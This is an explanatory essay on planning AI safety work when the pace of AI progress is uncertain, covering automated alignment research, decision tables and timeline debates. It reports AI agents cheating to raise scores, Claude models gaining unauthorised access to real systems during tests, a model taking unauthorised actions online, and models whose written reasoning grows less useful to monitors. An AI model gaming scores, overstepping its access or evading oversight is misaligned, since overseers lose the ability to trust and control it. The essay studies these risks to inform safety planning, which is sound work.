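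The example assumes that AI agents can do the kind of work that safety requires. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested this on ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception and flattering users by agreeing with them. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods and tried them on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed.

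The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers.

The comparison with people covered seven of the failures, for which 28 experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas. The agents beat the best human idea for each failure after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a researcher. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the training chips, which is less than the $1,200 for one researcher's full eight hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly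 150 attempts.

The fixes may also have worsened instruction following. Scores for it fell in all ten cases, by up to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but chance alone would rarely push all ten in the same direction.

In a test closer to what companies would need, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on alignment, while the released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

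All of this depended on quick, automatic scores. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. In a month, one chip could run 1,440 half-hour trials but only ten three-day trials. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. Better AI researchers might choose their ten trials more wisely, but each trial would still take three days. A slowdown would help automated research most with these long trials.

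Human review takes time too. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three case studies at Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon, and researchers who looked through them often formed wrong impressions. The agents sometimes cheated when told to raise a score, and it was hard to predict when they would.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automating research without an objective score could convince people that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. One reason is that the AIs doing the research would make correlated mistakes because, the paper notes, they share weights, training processes and data. Suppose three checks each miss a dangerous flaw 10% of the time. All three will miss it in 0.1% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 10% if they share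 the same blind spot. Running more copies of the same model doesn't solve this, but people could use the extra time from slower progress to develop checks that work differently.

In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Joe Carlsmith argues that human researchers are slow and few. If safety turns out to need a lot of work quickly, developers would have to either automate that work or greatly slow frontier AI development. A slowdown would be most valuable at a stage, if one exists, when AI can do difficult safety research but can't yet escape control.

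### What a slower frontier doesn't fix

Existing models would remain dangerous even if progress slowed. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The UK AI Security Institute then reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cites weak operational security as a cause, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

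Slower progress means living with such systems for longer before better safeguards arrive or better-behaved successors replace them. If the chance of a serious incident were 1% a month, the total risk would be 14% over 15 months and 26% over 30. Safety teams would have to use the extra time to cut the monthly risk by about half to keep the total the same.

Misuse of public models also follows a different timeline. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, favours using what she calls adaptation buffers over trying to stop capabilities from spreading (Toner, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*). A buffer is the time society has to adapt between the first demonstration of a capability, usually at high cost, and its wide availability (The Cognitive Revolution, *Helen Toner*).

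If only the frontier slows, the buffer shrinks, meaning open-weight models take less time to match each new frontier capability. Suppose open-weight models are 10 ECI points behind and gain 13.3 points a year, so they need about nine months to match a capability the frontier has just reached. If the frontier slows to seven points a year and open-weight models keep their pace, the gap falls to 3.7 points after a year, and they match the next new capability in little more than three months. Open-weight models reach any given level on the same date as before, so defenders against misuse gain no time unless those models slow too.

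Political interest could fade as well. At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Ord expects some people to dismiss warnings about AI once 2027 has passed without the events of *AI 2027*, because many media outlets presented that scenario as a prediction. But slower progress also gives governments more time to understand the risks and build their own expertise. Serious incidents with existing models would probably keep politicians interested even if new models were disappointing.

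### Why the cause of the slowdown matters

Two slowdowns can give safety researchers the same number of months but very different resources.

If companies run into technical limits, they may still have plenty of chips, staff and revenue. Researchers would have a fairly stable generation of models to study, and their results would stay relevant for longer. But companies would be searching hard for a new method, so the slowdown could end suddenly, and researchers couldn't plan safety work around it. The new method might also make existing safety research less useful. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) raises the possibility that today's approach is unusually safe, because models learn a lot about human values from human text. A system trained from scratch to win strategy games might be much harder to align.

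A shortage of money would directly harm safety work. Forethought notes that much of the wealth available for AI safety comes from investments in AI companies, whose valuations could crash. If a slowdown doubled the time available but cut a safety group's yearly budget by 70%, the group would have 60% as much to spend in total before dangerous AI arrived. AI companies might also give their own safety experiments fewer chips. Work that needs years but little money, such as developing standards, would suffer least.

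An agreement to slow down could leave budgets, chips and the best models in place. It could require companies to use some of the saved computation for safety, and it could give researchers a clear goal by specifying what companies had to achieve before speeding up again. Such an agreement would be hard to get. The Brussels Times reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, and an agreement that US President Donald Trump brokered in September relies mainly on self-regulation. An overhang, in which progress jumps once the slowdown ends, could also cancel part of the time gained.

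### Choosing a plan before the pace is known

Safety planners have to commit money and people before they know how fast AI will progress. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 405*, separates measures that are useful on any timeline from those that people would regret if AI arrived late. Outside testing organisations and better security are useful either way. Extreme security could make life miserable for a company's staff, mandatory testing before release adds friction, and both could provoke a backlash. If loud warnings about a particular danger prove wrong, the public could be less willing to listen to the next one.

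The table gives illustrative losses for two plans, including the harm each fails to prevent. The fast plan is to adopt these burdensome measures now and assign most people to urgent safeguards. The slow plan is to assign most of them to multi-year research, training and institutions.

| | Progress stays fast | Progress halves |
|---|---|---|
| Fast plan | 20 | 30 |
| Slow plan | 100 | 10 |

If p is the probability that progress halves, the expected costs are

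fast plan: 20(1 − p) + 30p = 20 + 10p

slow plan: 100(1 − p) + 10p = 100 − 90p.

With these costs, the two plans are equally good when p, the chance of slow progress, is 0.8, and the fast plan is better when p is lower. A planner could therefore think a slowdown quite likely and still be right to prepare for fast progress.

The general rule is

p = F / (F + S),

where F is the extra cost of having the slow plan when progress stays fast (here 80), and S is the extra cost of having the fast plan when progress slows (here 20). If the burdensome measures caused a backlash that set safety work back for years, S might also be 80, and the threshold would fall to 50%.

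The threshold also falls if urgent work would do little good. Suppose the fast plan would lead to a loss of 90 instead of 20 when progress stays fast, because there isn't enough time for it to succeed. F is then only 10, and the slow plan becomes better once the chance of slow progress exceeds one in three. People who are pessimistic about a fast transition can therefore have good reason to plan for slower progress.

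Planners can also combine the two plans. A plan that does most of the urgent work but also starts the cheapest long projects might cost 30 if progress stays fast and 15 if it halves. With the table's original costs, this plan would be the best of the three if the chance of slow progress was between 40% and about 93%. Starting a long project early often costs little, and planners can't recover the years lost by waiting.

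### Whether to concentrate on early AI

People who agree on how likely powerful AI is to arrive soon still disagree about whether safety work should concentrate on that possibility. The case for concentrating on it is that if AI did arrive soon, few people would have time to help and the risk would be higher, so each person's work would matter more. Planners also know more about the companies and models that would be involved. If AI takes longer, they can usually switch to longer projects, but they can't go back and do work that was needed earlier.

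*Timelines to what* weights one of Greenblatt's forecasts by how much difference a person could make in each period. About 44% of the importance then falls before 2029, and only 13% after 2036. Someone who did nothing but study for a master's degree until the end of 2028 would miss that 44%, and their later work would have to be about 1.8 times as effective to make up for it. The post concludes that it is better to join the effort now, even with less training.

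Forethought replies that this kind of argument leaves out how good the future would be if the work succeeded. It compares three cases, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. If AI doesn't take over, the 2027 case carries a higher risk that a few people seize control, and in the 2045 case authoritarian states would probably have more influence. Two people separately estimated the value of a future without an AI takeover, and both put it highest in the 2035 case, at 29% and 54% more than in the 2027 case.

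If both cases are equally likely, someone should therefore favour the 2027 case only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by at least 29% more there than in the 2035 case, or by at least 54% more on the higher estimate. Suppose a researcher could cut the risk by 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 case and by one point in the 2035 case. Work on the 2027 case would be worth 16% more than work on the 2035 case using the 29% threshold, but 3% less using the 54% threshold. These values are so close that the choice would depend on how likely the researcher thinks each case is, and many forecasters have moved their dates earlier since Forethought published its note in January.

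Forethought still recommends that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately focus on scenarios where AI arrives early. It advises funders to give more thought to arrival around 2035, because they can't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars within a year or two. For work on improving the future once humanity has avoided a takeover, it tentatively favours focusing on even later dates. It has little confidence in its estimates and says the ranking could have been different if it had made them on another day.

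Ord thinks that governments and academics should do more to prepare for early AI, but that people already working on AI safety may have gone too far in focusing on it. His median forecast for AI powerful enough to transform the world is 2038, with about a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years. He points to the field of AI governance, which barely existed ten years ago and now has hundreds of practitioners. If its founders had worked only on projects that produced results within three years, governments would have far fewer experts to call on today.

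Toner (2025) points out in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* that many people who now expect advanced AI late expect it in 10 to 20 years, which counted as early before ChatGPT. This makes the disagreement over timelines look smaller. A summary of her essay lists better ways to measure AI, independent bodies to verify companies' claims, international agreement on safety and more technical expertise in government. These all take years, so even someone who expects powerful AI in 15 years has good reason to start on them now.

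The case for concentrating on scenarios where advanced AI arrives early is strongest for individuals who are already trained and well placed. It is much weaker for the field as a whole, which includes students, funders and diplomats who can't all be useful by 2028. Experienced researchers could work on urgent safeguards while others start projects that need a decade.

### What should change the plan

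Planners should decide in advance what evidence would change their minds, because opinions about AI progress can change much faster than the trend itself. The forecast for strong general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later, according to Wiblin. Within months, leading forecasters were moving their dates earlier again. A team that had dropped its urgent projects at the end of 2025 would have dropped them just before models improved sharply.

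The decision table implies that planners should need more evidence to relax their schedule than to tighten it. Suppose a planner gives slow progress a 30% chance. To pass the 80% threshold for adopting the slow plan, they need evidence about nine times as likely under slow progress as under fast progress. If they later reach 85% and adopt that plan, evidence only 1.4 times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress would bring them back to the threshold.

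| Observation | Reasonable change of plan |
|---|---|
| For a year, new models from at least two leading companies fall clearly below the trend under unchanged test conditions | Move more people to multi-year research and training, but keep the urgent safeguards |
| Cloud companies cancel large chip orders or can't refinance their debts | Protect safety budgets immediately, and don't assume that models will slow down at once |
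| Leading developers accept a limit that outsiders can verify | Schedule work around the conditions for lifting it, and watch developers who haven't joined |
| AI research speeds up again without faster growth in chips | Bring deadlines forward and prepare long projects for handing over to AI |
| An open-weight model matches a dangerous capability that companies had restricted | Treat that danger as present, whatever the frontier is doing |

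Wiblin expects the years from 2028 to 2032 to be decisive, because AI companies have grown partly by taking chips, electricity and technical staff from the rest of the economy. At current growth rates, little will be left to take by 2032. Planners should therefore check in 2028 whether these inputs can keep growing, even if they have seen no slowdown by then, and they can schedule that review now.

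Even if capability stops rising, safety teams could also need tools that read a model's internal activity earlier than planned. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the next models continue this trend, monitors that depend on written reasoning could fail before any of the dates in the capability forecasts.
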